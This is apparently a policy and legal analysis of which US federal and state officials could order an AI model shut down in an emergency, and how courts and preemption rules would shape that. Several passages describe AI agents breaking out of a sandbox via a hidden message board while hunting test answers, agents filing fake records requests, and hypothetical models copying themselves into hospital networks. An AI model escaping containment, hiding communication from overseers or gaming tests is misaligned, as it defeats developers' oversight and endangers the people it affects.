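| Who acts, and how | Foreign attack case | Dangerous model case | Loss-of-control case |
|---|---|---|---|
| FBI alone | Investigate, and clean victims' machines with their consent | Ask the developer for information | Help consenting victims and warn the developer |
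| FBI with a court order | Search, seize or clean computers, including remotely | Pursue customers who commit crimes with the model, but not stop lawful sales | Search and seize machines, with a weaker legal basis once it is clear that nobody intended a crime |
| Intelligence agencies alone | Collect intelligence abroad and lend experts to the FBI | Test the model if the developer agrees | Look for foreign involvement and lend experts |
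| Intelligence agencies with a court order | Monitor foreign powers and their agents at home, starting up to seven days before the application in an emergency | Monitor foreign agents who use the model | Nothing, unless a foreign power or its agent is involved |
| Intelligence agencies, only on the president's order | Covert action abroad | Nothing against the American developer | Perhaps covert action against copies abroad |
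| Military alone | Defend its own networks and advise the FBI | Give technical advice | Defend its own networks and advise the FBI |
| Military, only on the president's order | Attack servers abroad, and perhaps disable one at home if the attack resembles war | Nothing, unless the Insurrection Act applies | Use troops at home if the Insurrection Act applies |

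## What may a governor do?

If an AI system put lives across California at risk, the governor could probably order the company running it to shut it down. No federal official clearly has that power over an American developer. The governor would first have to proclaim an emergency, and in some other states the governor would soon need the legislature's consent to continue the emergency. The governors of California and Virginia issued orders about AI in 2026, but neither order declared an emergency, and both instructed state agencies rather than AI companies.

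### What counts as an emergency?

State emergency laws generally allow the governor to proclaim that a disaster exists or is near and then use special powers until the emergency ends. States differ mainly in which events qualify, what the governor may then do, and how long the powers last.

California's Emergency Services Act recognizes three kinds of emergency. Cities and counties can proclaim a local emergency. A "state of war emergency" begins automatically if an enemy attacks the country, or if the federal government warns that an attack is probable or imminent. For most other disasters, the governor proclaims a "state of emergency". The definition on FindLaw requires a disaster or "extreme peril to the safety of persons and property" that is likely to be too large for any single city or county to control.

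The act lists examples of what might cause such conditions, including fires, epidemics and riots. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 532* (2018) added cyberterrorism to the list, and the Legislature's *SB468* later added electromagnetic pulse attacks.

A foreign group's attack on hospital computers would easily count as "cyberterrorism". An AI system acting on its own fits less well, because the act's list does not define the word and terrorism usually implies a person with a purpose. But the governor could rely instead on the end of the list, "or other conditions", which excludes only labor disputes and conditions that cause a state of war emergency. A developer might argue that "other conditions" must resemble the listed ones. That would not help it much, since the list includes fires and epidemics, which can occur without anyone intending harm.

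The amount of danger would matter more than its source. An escaped system that was shutting down hospitals in several counties would almost certainly qualify as an emergency. The July break-in at Hugging Face probably would not have, because it did not obviously endanger anyone and OpenAI could stop its own agents without help from any county. For a dangerous model on sale, the governor would have to show that it already created extreme peril, which would be hard before anyone had used it to do serious harm.

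Some states have wording that suits an AI accident better. In *Examples of States that Expressly Include/Define Cyber Incidents in Emergency Management*, a list for the National Conference of State Legislatures, Greenberg (2021) identified at least seven states whose emergency laws mention cyber incidents. Virginia's definition of a cyber incident closely follows the one in the federal Directive 41. The definition requires neither a human attacker nor a hostile motive, but an incident counts as a disaster only if it also threatens damage, suffering or loss of life. North Carolina's law includes any "technological failure or accident" that threatens widespread or severe harm, a description that fits a failed sandbox well.

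### What could California's governor order?

After a proclamation, the governor takes charge of all state agencies and may use "all police power vested in the state" within the affected area. The governor's written orders take effect immediately and have the force of law. SCOCAblog's *It's Time to Amend the Emergency Services Act* traces this language to World War II, when Californians feared a Japanese attack and legislators wanted the governor to be able to respond without declaring martial law. Judges hardly examined the language before COVID-19.

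In June 2020 Governor Gavin Newsom used the act to change the rules for the November election, including how many polling places counties had to open. Two members of the state assembly sued. A trial judge ruled that the governor could not make or amend statutes, even in an emergency, but the California Court of Appeal overturned that ruling in *Newsom v. Superior Court of Sutter County* (2021). Another district of the same court agreed in *Ghost Golf, Inc. v. Newsom* (2024), a case about pandemic restrictions on an indoor mini-golf course and a Mexican restaurant. The judges decided the case even though the restrictions had ended, because the question could arise in any kind of emergency.

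California's legislature has given the governor the state's whole police power for the length of an emergency. Governor Newsom used that power in 2020 to close every business in the state that he considered nonessential. Ordering one San Francisco developer to switch off one model would be a narrower use of it. A president who gave the same order would have to argue about what Congress meant by its silence. The company could still deny that an emergency existed, or argue that the governor's order violated the federal Constitution or conflicted with federal law. Willfully disobeying a lawful order is a misdemeanor, punishable by up to six months in jail and a $1,000 fine.

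The governor can also take property. The text in Justia's *2023 California Code* (2023) lets the governor "commandeer or utilize any private property or personnel" that the response needs, as long as the state pays the reasonable value. California's governor could seize a data center and give its computing power to people repairing hospital software, while the Defense Production Act gives the president no such power to take one over. The word "personnel" suggests that the governor could also call on a developer's engineers, though forcing unwilling people to work would raise serious constitutional objections. The California law protects newspapers, news wire services, and radio and television stations from being commandeered. Legislators wrote that exception in 1970, and it does not mention websites or AI companies.

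*Government Code section 8571*, reproduced by Public.Law, also lets the governor suspend state regulations and regulatory statutes that would delay the response. For example, if purchasing rules required weeks of competitive bidding, the governor could suspend them and hire security specialists the same day. The governor cannot suspend federal law this way.

Much of this work could start before an emergency. The *California Emergency Services Act*, as published by the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) in 2021, directs the governor to prepare emergency orders in advance whenever practicable and exempts those orders from the state's usual rulemaking procedure. The governor may also survey private industries and facilities and order test exercises. State lawyers could therefore draft a shutdown order now, leaving blanks for the company and the model, and practice delivering it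 outside business hours.

Such an order would work best against a developer whose managers are in California. They could often shut down servers in Ohio remotely, so the order might stop machines in a building that California's police could not enter. If the managers refused, California could punish them but would need Ohio's help to reach the servers. Like federal officials, the governor could do very little about published weights.

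California's emergencies have no fixed end date. The governor must end one as soon as conditions allow, and the legislature can end one by a concurrent resolution, which the governor cannot veto. The governor's emergency orders lapse when the emergency ends. The legislature's power to end an emergency is a stronger check than Congress has over a national emergency, but it did little to shorten the COVID-19 emergency, which lasted from March 2020 until early 2023.

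### Have legislatures cut these powers too far?

In Kentucky, a governor's emergency orders expire 30 days after the proclamation unless the legislature approves an extension. A search for hidden copies of a model could take longer than that. Kentucky's part-time legislature might not be in session to extend the orders, and a developer that disliked an order might wait for it to expire.

Kentucky is one of many states that restricted their governors during or after the pandemic. In *Gubernatorial Emergency Powers*, Schwab counts 15 states whose legislatures passed such laws and adds Michigan, where a court reduced the governor's powers at the legislature's urging. Together these states have about 43% of the country's population. Some of the laws set time limits, a few as short as ten days. Others ban particular measures, such as closing businesses or restricting religious gatherings. Pennsylvania's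 legislature went furthest. It could not override the governor's vetoes, so it proposed a constitutional amendment, which voters approved in May 2021. Disaster declarations there now expire after 21 days unless the legislature extends them.

Schwab, a former general counsel of Pennsylvania, considers most of these changes a mistake. He separates "structural disablements", which stop a state from responding, from "principled constraints", which hold the governor accountable for the response without halting it. He puts automatic expiry and bans on specific measures in the first group. He argues that a governor can act within hours, while a legislature has to assemble, debate and vote, and that because of gerrymandering its majority may not represent most of the state's voters. He would prefer that the legislature convene automatically in an emergency. Lawmakers could then review particular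 orders without ending the whole emergency, and the public could vote on a prolonged one.

The California trial judge made much of the case for limits in the ruling that the Court of Appeal overturned. By November 2020 Newsom had issued more than 50 orders changing state statutes, and the emergency had no end in sight. The government argued that lawmakers could always end it. The judge called this "not a realistic or effective" answer, and the judge had a point, because a legislature that objects to one order may still want the rest of the response to continue. SCOCAblog also recommends amending the act, even though the governor won in court. Schwab himself accepts that unchecked governors are dangerous, and his complaint about unrepresentative legislatures is weaker in Pennsylvania, where a statewide majority of voters approved the change.

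Nobody has yet shown that the new limits made a disaster response worse, and Schwab leaves that question to future research. For AI, the bans look more harmful than the deadlines. A 30-day deadline, like the limits proposed for national emergencies, still lets a governor act immediately. But a law against closing businesses in an emergency might prevent a governor from shutting down a data center even while a model running there was attacking hospitals. Legislators wrote those bans with restaurants and churches in mind, and they could add an exception for dangerous computer systems while still limiting what governors may do in the next pandemic.

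### What if the legislature has to lead?

If governors have lost some of their power, state legislatures may have to do more. *In Event of an (AI) Emergency* (Frazier, 2024) argues that scholars have neglected these legislatures. It notes that 35 state constitutions contain a "continuity of government" provision, based on a template that the federal government promoted during the Cold War. These provisions typically let a legislature fill vacant offices quickly and take other steps to keep government running after a disaster. Legislatures have rarely invoked them, so judges have not settled what triggers them or how much power they give.

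Frazier expects AI to make severe disruption more likely, whether through attacks on infrastructure, interference in elections or economic upheaval. He wants scholars to work out now what the provisions mean, and states to amend the unclear ones now, because a legislature in a crisis would have no time to argue about its own authority. His proposed method of interpretation gives a lot of weight to the provisions' policy goals.

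That advice is sensible but would matter only in an extreme case, such as an attack that prevented lawmakers from gathering or left key offices empty. Many of the continuity provisions refer to disasters caused by enemy attack, so they would fit a foreign government's use of AI much better than an accident in an American laboratory. They also address a different problem from the one in July. A state whose legislature can still meet does not need a continuity provision to regulate a developer, since it can pass an ordinary law under its police power.

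### What governors did in 2026

On September 18, two months after the Hugging Face intrusion, Newsom signed *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). He cited the "State Constitution and statutes" as his authority but did not name the Emergency Services Act. He also did not proclaim an emergency, and the order therefore did not activate any of the powers described above.

The order sets deadlines for carrying out two laws that Newsom had signed earlier that month. SB 813 creates a system for certifying independent organizations that check AI models for safety risks. AB 1405 sets standards for AI auditors and creates a public registry of them, according to *Governor Newsom issues executive order to accelerate independent oversight* (2026). The state's Government Operations Agency must publish the criteria for organizations certified under SB 813 by May 1, 2027, and meet the first requirements for auditors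 by December 1, 2027. Newsom leaves office in January, so his successor will have to enforce or change the deadlines.

The agency also had until November 16, 2026 to recommend changes to the state's AI safety laws, after consulting Cal OES and national experts. Newsom asked for advice on whether these four requirements would be feasible and effective:

- independent checkers working inside the largest developers' laboratories
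- outside verification of the safety documents that developers must file
- a "kill switch" for frontier models, with regular checks that it works
- a wider definition of the incidents that companies must report

The kill switch is only a proposal. Newsom did not order any company to build one, and the legislature would have to pass a law to require it. Such a law could make developers build the switch before a crisis, which an emergency order cannot do. A governor may order a shutdown once a crisis begins, but the order will fail if the developer has no reliable way to carry it out.

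Virginia's governor, Abigail Spanberger, signed *Executive Order 22* (2026) on the same day as Newsom's order. Much of it deals with data centers and their effects on electricity bills, water and neighbors. It also creates a "rapid-response" AI task force. Spanberger relied on the executive branch article of Virginia's constitution and on two sections of the state code's title on government administration. She did not cite the separate title on military and emergency law, which contains Virginia's emergency powers. She had declared an emergency over a drought two days earlier. The Governor of Virginia's *Executive Actions* (2026) labels the drought order a declaration of emergency but does not label either of her AI actions that way.

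The second AI action, Executive Directive 6, followed on October 23. Its title describes a "preparedness approach" to cyber threats from AI and from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable ones. According to the announcement in the Governor of Virginia's *October Releases* (2026), the directive directs the state's public safety secretary to write a plan for preventing and responding to cyberattacks. It also sets up a consortium of emergency managers, universities and companies, and calls for regular briefings with leading AI developers. Spanberger said she would keep using her "authority as Governor of Virginia" against these risks.

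Spanberger could point to a local example. Anthropic had disclosed that its agents had taken unintended actions on government websites, and in Virginia they had submitted fake public records requests to the Department of Education. Spanberger understood that the agents had not accessed any sensitive information. Even under Virginia's broad definition of a cyber incident, a few fake requests would hardly amount to a disaster, so planning was more suitable than an emergency declaration.

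Governors can instruct their own agencies without emergency powers, but they would need those powers or a new statute to instruct a developer. A developer could decline one of Virginia's briefings without breaking the law, unless another statute required it to attend.

### What must AI companies report to the states?

A governor can proclaim an emergency only after learning of one. California and New York have passed laws requiring AI developers to report certain incidents. California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026 (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, 2026). New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

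| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Developers of frontier models | Developers of frontier models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York |
| To whom | Cal OES | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Ordinary deadline | 15 days after discovering the incident | 72 hours after concluding, or having good reason to believe, that an incident has occurred |
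| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police |
| What the recipient may do | Review the report and share it with the governor, the legislature, state agencies or the federal government | Review the report and share it with other government bodies, including the attorney general |
| Maximum penalty for a large developer | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |

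*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White) singles out the difference in deadlines. That difference would have mattered in July if the laws had covered the incident. OpenAI realized on July 20 that its agents were responsible. Counted from that date, a 72-hour deadline would have expired on July 23 and a 15-day deadline on August 4, after the company had shut down the research model.

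New York's reporting period may also start earlier. Under the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the final text of the act, a developer must report once it knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened. A company therefore could not postpone its report just by delaying a formal conclusion. OpenAI had several warnings before July 20, though officials might have struggled to prove that any one of them was enough to require a report.

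The bigger problem is what counts as an incident. The New York act covers four situations:

- someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe

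A "catastrophic" risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. California's definitions are similar. The July escape injured nobody, and its known damage was far below $1 billion. OpenAI's agents arguably came closest to the fourth situation, since they used a hidden message board and broke out of their sandbox. But the company could have replied that the agents were looking for test answers, not trying to deceive it, and that their behavior did not show a higher risk of catastrophe. Newsom's proposed wider definition is meant to close this gap, and his office gives the Hugging Face attack as an example of what it should cover.

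Both laws also define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A developer that trains a very capable model with less computing power has no duty to report incidents, however serious. Every frontier developer must report incidents, but only those with more than $500 million in annual revenue face the fines.

Officials may get some warning before an incident. New York will require large developers to send regular summaries, normally every three months, of any catastrophic risks they have found in using their own models internally, and California has a similar rule. These summaries could alert officials to a research model like the one that escaped in July. However, the summaries are confidential, and the companies do the assessments themselves.

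Neither law gives the office that receives a report an express power to shut down a model. In California, reports go to Cal OES, which is part of the governor's office and helps run the state's disaster response. A serious report received in the evening could lead to a proclamation and a shutdown order that night. New York's reports will go to a financial regulator, whose staff would first have to recognize the danger and call the governor's emergency officials.

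## Who prevails when Washington and a state disagree?

Valid federal law overrides conflicting state law, but the president's disapproval alone does not. Congress has not passed a law that broadly displaces state AI rules. If a governor ordered a model shut down and the president wanted it kept running, the federal government would need to show that the order conflicted with a federal statute or violated the Constitution.

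### When federal law overrides state law

Congress can preempt state law by saying so in a statute. Judges also find preemption when nobody could obey both laws, when the state law would frustrate Congress's purpose, or when Congress has regulated a subject so fully that it left no room for state law. In health and safety cases, judges usually presume that Congress did not mean to displace state law. An agency's regulations can also preempt state law if Congress gave the agency the power to issue them.

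An executive order generally cannot override state law by itself. President George W. Bush directed state courts to follow an international court's ruling about Mexican prisoners, but the Supreme Court held in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) that his memorandum did not bind Texas, because neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him the power to give state courts that order. Presidents are more likely to prevail in foreign affairs. In 2003 the Court set aside a California law on Holocaust-era insurance because it interfered with the president's agreements with European governments. The president would therefore have the strongest position against a state in the foreign attack case, especially if the order imposed sanctions that IEEPA authorizes.

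Congress can override state law, but it cannot order state officials to carry out a federal program. In *Printz v. United States* (1997), the Supreme Court struck down a requirement that local sheriffs check the backgrounds of handgun buyers. *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018) applied the same principle to legislatures, holding that Congress could not forbid states to legalize sports betting. The Court added that a federal law can preempt state law only if it regulates private parties. Congress could therefore free AI developers from state safety rules, but it could not make California's emergency office inspect those developers.

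Congress may instead offer states money in exchange for cooperation. It must state the conditions clearly and relate them to the purpose of the program, and it may not offer so much that a state has no real choice. A president who wants to add conditions needs permission from Congress.

### What states may not regulate

States may not regulate the federal government directly or discriminate against it or its contractors. This rule goes back to 1819, when the Supreme Court stopped Maryland from taxing the national bank. But contractors must usually obey the same neutral state laws as other companies.

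States also may not favor their own businesses over those of other states or place an undue burden on interstate commerce. The leading recent case is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers lived in very tight pens. Nearly all the pork Californians eat comes from other states, so most of the affected farmers were there. The Court upheld the law and rejected the argument that a state law is almost always invalid if it changes how companies operate elsewhere. But most of the justices kept a test under which a neutral law can still fail if its burden on commerce clearly exceeds its local benefits.

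A California order to shut down a model that was endangering Californians would probably pass that test, even though customers in every state would lose access. California would have a weaker case if it ordered an Ohio company to switch off servers in Ohio.

### The December 2025 order

On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It directs federal officials to put pressure on the states in several ways:

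- The attorney general must create a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department must list "onerous" state laws and deny those states leftover money from a federal broadband program.
- Other agencies must consider attaching similar conditions to their grants.
- The Federal Communications Commission and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) must look for ways to preempt some state rules.

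The order also calls for a bill to preempt state AI laws, with exceptions for child safety, data center infrastructure and states' own use of AI. The Center for American Progress points out that these exceptions apply only to the proposed bill. The task force could still sue over a child safety law.

The attorney general set up the AI Litigation Task Force on January 9, 2026. It cannot displace a state law on its own. The Justice Department has to sue and win an injunction, according to JD Supra's *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force*.

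Its first major case was in Colorado, where Elon Musk's company xAI had sued over a law against discrimination by AI systems. The Justice Department joined the suit on April 24, arguing that the law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. Three days later, with both sides' agreement, a magistrate judge barred Colorado from enforcing the law or any replacement passed in that session. The order lasts until two weeks after the court rules on an injunction, which xAI has not yet requested, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*. In May Colorado replaced the law with a milder one. The state had already postponed the original in 2025, so the lawsuit may not have been the main reason for the change. By mid-November no judge had ruled on the merits.

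Minnesota has so far kept its ban on AI tools that make nude images of real people. xAI sued in July, days before the law took effect. The Justice Department filed a statement criticizing the law but took no side on whether to block it (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). On September 4 the judge refused to block the law, mainly because xAI had waited three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm. He did not decide whether the law was constitutional, and xAI appealed (AI Challenge Watch, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*).

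Neither case has produced a theory that would defeat an emergency shutdown. The equal protection argument depends on how Colorado's law treated race and sex, and the Minnesota suit is about free speech. The executive order includes a suggested argument that state laws burden interstate commerce, but after *Ross* that argument would be hard to win against a neutral safety order.

Washington has been slow to act on its funding threat. Commerce was supposed to publish its list by March 11, along with guidance on which states could use the leftover broadband money. The agency in charge postponed the guidance (Broadband Breakfast, *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding*, 2026). About $20 billion was still on hold on June 30, when the agency's head promised new guidance "this summer" (Roll Call, *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold*, 2026). A state might also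 take the money and fight about the conditions later. In November California accepted $1.4 billion in federal broadband funds while standing by net neutrality laws that the program forbids (Johnson, *California accepts big broadband money from Trump*, 2026).

On July 1 the FTC proposed a policy statement under which federal law would preempt a state law like the one Colorado had already repealed, where the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). A policy statement is not a binding regulation, so even a final one would mostly give companies something to cite in court.

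### Should there be one national rule?

The administration argues that 50 sets of rules are hard to follow, particularly for start-ups, and that the United States could lose its lead over foreign rivals as a result. States passed 145 AI-related laws in 2025, over 50% more than the year before. The administration also objects to states regulating beyond their borders. That worry is reasonable for frontier models, since a developer usually sells the same model everywhere and the strictest large state can end up setting the standard. Two critics of New York's RAISE Act called the state a "de facto national regulator" in a letter, according to S&P Global.

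State officials reply that they are acting because Congress has not. Many would welcome a national standard. In September a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general urged Congress to immediately create a comprehensive framework for AI development (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans*, 2026). They object to losing their own laws before a federal one exists. The Senate shared that concern in 2025, when it voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.

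The states currently have the better argument on emergencies. A governor may be the only official with clear authority to order an American developer to shut down a model, so broad preemption could leave nobody with that authority. A national rule would be better if it gave the authority to a federal official, who could reach servers in every state.

Proposals in Congress have become narrower. In June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft that would have preempted state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Their FRONTIER Act would stop states from placing new obligations on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It would preserve generally applicable state laws, which probably include a governor's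 emergency powers. But a governor might hear about an incident later if the bill displaced state reporting rules.

On November 19 Trahan proposed changing the bill so that more protective state laws would survive. If Congress then gave companies 15 days to report an incident, New York could probably keep its 72-hour deadline. Democrats will control the House in January, which improves the chances of Trahan's version.

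### Who commands the National Guard?

Either a governor or the president can command the National Guard, depending on the type of duty. The Guard has cyber specialists as well as soldiers.

| Type of duty | Who commands | Who pays | Police work |
|---|---|---|---|
| State active duty | Governor | Usually the state | State law decides |
| Title 32 duty | Governor | Federal government | Possible, because the Posse Comitatus Act generally does not apply |
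| Title 10 duty, or "federalized" | President | Federal government | Generally barred by the Posse Comitatus Act |

In July 2025, Minnesota's governor, Tim Walz, activated National Guard cyber specialists after a cyberattack on the city of St. Paul. A governor could do the same if an AI system attacked hospitals. Under Title 32, the federal government could pay for the mission while the governor kept command, but the governor could refuse to take part.

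A president who wants to use National Guard troops over a governor's objection must federalize them, and the Supreme Court has made that harder. In 2025 Trump tried to use hundreds of Guard members to support immigration enforcement in the Chicago area. He relied on a law that lets a president call up the Guard when he is "unable with the regular forces to execute the laws". A judge blocked the deployment in October, and on December 23 the Supreme Court voted six to three to leave that ruling in place, according to Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Rejects Trump Use of National Guard in Chicago* (2025).

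In *Trump v. Illinois*, the Court said that "regular forces" probably means the regular military. The president must therefore have legal authority to enforce the law with the military before he can claim that the military is not enough. The Posse Comitatus Act usually denies him that authority, and the government had "failed to identify" an exception (Richardson, 2025, *Supreme Court Won’t Let Trump Deploy National Guard in Illinois*).

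That decision was a preliminary one on an emergency request. According to Just Security, two routes remain open, the Insurrection Act and a claim of inherent constitutional power, but the Court's reasoning creates obstacles for both.

If California's governor refused to send Guard specialists into a data center, the president probably could not use the law invoked in Chicago to federalize them just for that task. The law also covers invasion and rebellion, but an escaped model is neither, and even a foreign cyberattack is hard to call an invasion.

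The president could more easily take the specialists away from the governor. After declaring a national emergency, a president can call up Guard units for military service for up to two years without the governor's consent. Those units could then defend the Pentagon's networks but generally could not search or seize a private company's servers. In a nationwide attack, a governor could lose the state's best cyber team when the state needed it most.

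### California shuts down a model that Washington needs

Suppose a San Francisco company's model, running on servers in California, starts copying itself into hospital networks. The governor proclaims an emergency and orders the company to switch the model off. CISA uses the same model to find intruders in federal networks, and the Homeland Security secretary tells the company to keep it running.

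The secretary's instruction has no legal force unless a statute authorizes it. CISA's contract gives the agency rights against the company but does not override state law. Federal lawyers could argue that California is interfering with federal operations. They would probably lose if the governor addressed the order to the company and treated all its customers alike, although a judge might hesitate if the order left federal networks undefended. California could not enforce the order against a copy that CISA ran on its own computers.

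The federal government's best option would be a priority order under the Defense Production Act, if that power was still in force. If the company could not obey both that order and California's, the federal order would prevail. The Act protects companies that comply from penalties as well as damages, which would help the company if California tried to fine it.

Even then, the priority order would protect only the service CISA had bought, so California could still make the company cut off everyone else. The two governments might agree to give CISA an isolated copy and shut down the rest, if engineers could show that the copy was safe.

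### Washington shuts down a system that a state needs

Suppose AI agents in an Ohio data center are attacking power plants. The president identifies a grid security emergency, and the energy secretary orders the local utility to disconnect the data center and orders its owner to turn off the backup generators. The data center also runs the software that dispatches ambulances across Ohio, so the governor orders the utility to keep the power on.

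The utility must follow the secretary's order, because section 215A of the Federal Power Act authorizes it and the utility cannot obey both officials. The danger to Ohio's patients does not change which order prevails. The governor could ask the secretary to reconsider, or go to court and argue that the agents do not threaten the grid. If time allows, the secretary must consult the authorities in Canada and Mexico before issuing such an order, but the section does not expressly require the secretary to call the governor. A sensible secretary would call anyway, because even an hour's notice could let dispatchers switch to radios and paper maps.

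Washington could not order Ohio's police to enforce the shutdown or state engineers to search for copies of the agents. But Ohio could not use that limit to protect a data center it owned. In *Reno v. Condon* (2000), the Supreme Court upheld a federal privacy law that applied to state motor vehicle departments, because the law regulated them as database owners and did not make them police anyone else. The secretary could probably treat Ohio like any other data center owner.

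The governor would have a much better case if the agents were attacking banks rather than the grid, because a federal order to cut the power would then need a legal basis other than section 215A. Without one, the governor's order to keep the ambulances running would probably prevail.

Washington can also disable a state service without addressing the state. If Ohio's dispatchers had relied on Fable 5 in June, they would have lost access to it on the same Friday night as all its other users.

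A governor who used the National Guard to keep utility workers away from the switches would probably lose control of the troops to the president. In 1957 Arkansas's governor, Orval Faubus, used the state's Guard to keep nine Black students out of a Little Rock high school despite a federal court's desegregation order. President Dwight Eisenhower invoked laws that are now part of the Insurrection Act, federalized the Arkansas Guard and sent Army paratroopers to escort the students inside.

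## What could the courts stop, and how quickly?

A federal judge can pause an emergency order within a day, but when Anthropic challenged the Pentagon in 2026, the first rulings took about a month. The export order against Fable 5 lasted 18 days, less time than those rulings took. Judges are most willing to stop officials who punish a company for its opinions or use a power Congress never gave them, and least willing to question a claim that national security required immediate action.

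The Pentagon dispute is the best evidence so far of how courts would treat government orders involving AI, because two courts reviewed closely related orders against the same company and reached opposite results.

### Two labels for one company

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. In later contract talks, the company gave up most of its limits on military use but kept those on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. According to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits and could not see how the Pentagon used its models.

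Dario Amodei publicly refused the Pentagon's final demand on February 26, 2026. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. A little over an hour later, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that his department would label the company a supply-chain risk, and that no military contractor could do any business with it. On March 4 Anthropic received formal notice that the Pentagon was acting under two different laws.

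| | Section 3252 of the defense code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 2010 | 2018 |
| Who might cause the harm | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage or otherwise subvert a system | Sabotage or otherwise "manipulate" a product |
| What the company can lose | Work on sensitive military systems | Potentially all federal contracts |
| Which court hears the challenge | A federal trial court | The D.C. Circuit |
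| Result for Anthropic | Won on August 27 | Lost on September 25 |

According to Lawfare, only one use of either law had been publicly reported before this dispute. A designation keeps a product out of government systems and out of contractors' work on those systems, but neither law can take a model off the public market.

### Why Anthropic won in California

Officials may stop buying from a company, but they may not punish it for criticizing them. Judge Rita Lin found that they had punished Anthropic for its criticism. Trump had called the company's staff "Leftwing nut jobs", Hegseth had accused the company of "arrogance", and the memo behind the designation listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason for distrust.

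The government replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused quietly. Lin did not accept this. The limits on Claude's use had been in place for two years. During that time the Pentagon had given Anthropic a top secret clearance, and nobody had recorded a supply-chain concern before the dispute became public. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Emil Michael, the under secretary who wrote the memo, emailed Anthropic to say the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

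Lin also held that the designation did not fit section 3252, which she read as covering secret sabotage and not open insistence on contract terms. The memo had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation. The company gave evidence that it could not access a model once the Pentagon had installed it, and the government dropped the claim.

The Pentagon had also broken its own procedures. Its regulations assign the risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while he was negotiating the contract. Congress requires the secretary to explain which less intrusive measures he considered, but Hegseth's notices to Congress did not include that explanation.

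Lin set the designation aside and ruled that agencies could not carry out the president's directive, but she left the Pentagon free to choose another AI supplier. The suit had narrowed the orders before she ruled. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, government lawyers told the court that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, which Hegseth's announcement had appeared to forbid.

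Joel Thayer, who had filed a brief supporting the government, objected that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier keeps control over lawful military uses of its product (Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*). That uncertainty is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, which Lin allowed, but it does not justify making a company that supplies the Army with boots stop using Claude for its accounting.

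### Why Anthropic lost in Washington

A month later, a D.C. Circuit panel upheld the designation under the 2018 law by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), which uses the administration's name for the Defense Department. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, noted that the law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product, and held that it requires no bad motive. The definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic could not switch Claude off remotely, but it shaped Claude's behavior when training each new version, and the Pentagon could not keep using old versions forever.

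The majority also rejected the free speech claim. In its view the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting AI regulation.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. The statute lists "manipulate" alongside words such as "sabotage", so she concluded that Congress meant deliberate, deceptive acts, not a contractor's honest enforcement of limits it had disclosed. She warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

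The difference between the statutes explains much of the split. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition. The free speech findings are harder to reconcile, because both courts were explaining the same dispute. But Lin was also judging the ban on contractors' unrelated business, which is hard to see as anything but punishment. The D.C. Circuit was reviewing only the exclusion from the Pentagon's own supply chain, which a failed negotiation could plausibly explain.

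The majority's reading would give officials very broad power, because every AI developer shapes its models in training and so could "manipulate" what it sells to the government. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Frazier criticizes the panel for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words point to different threats (*Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, 2026).

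The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. The full court has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. The designation under the 2018 law stands until the full court acts.

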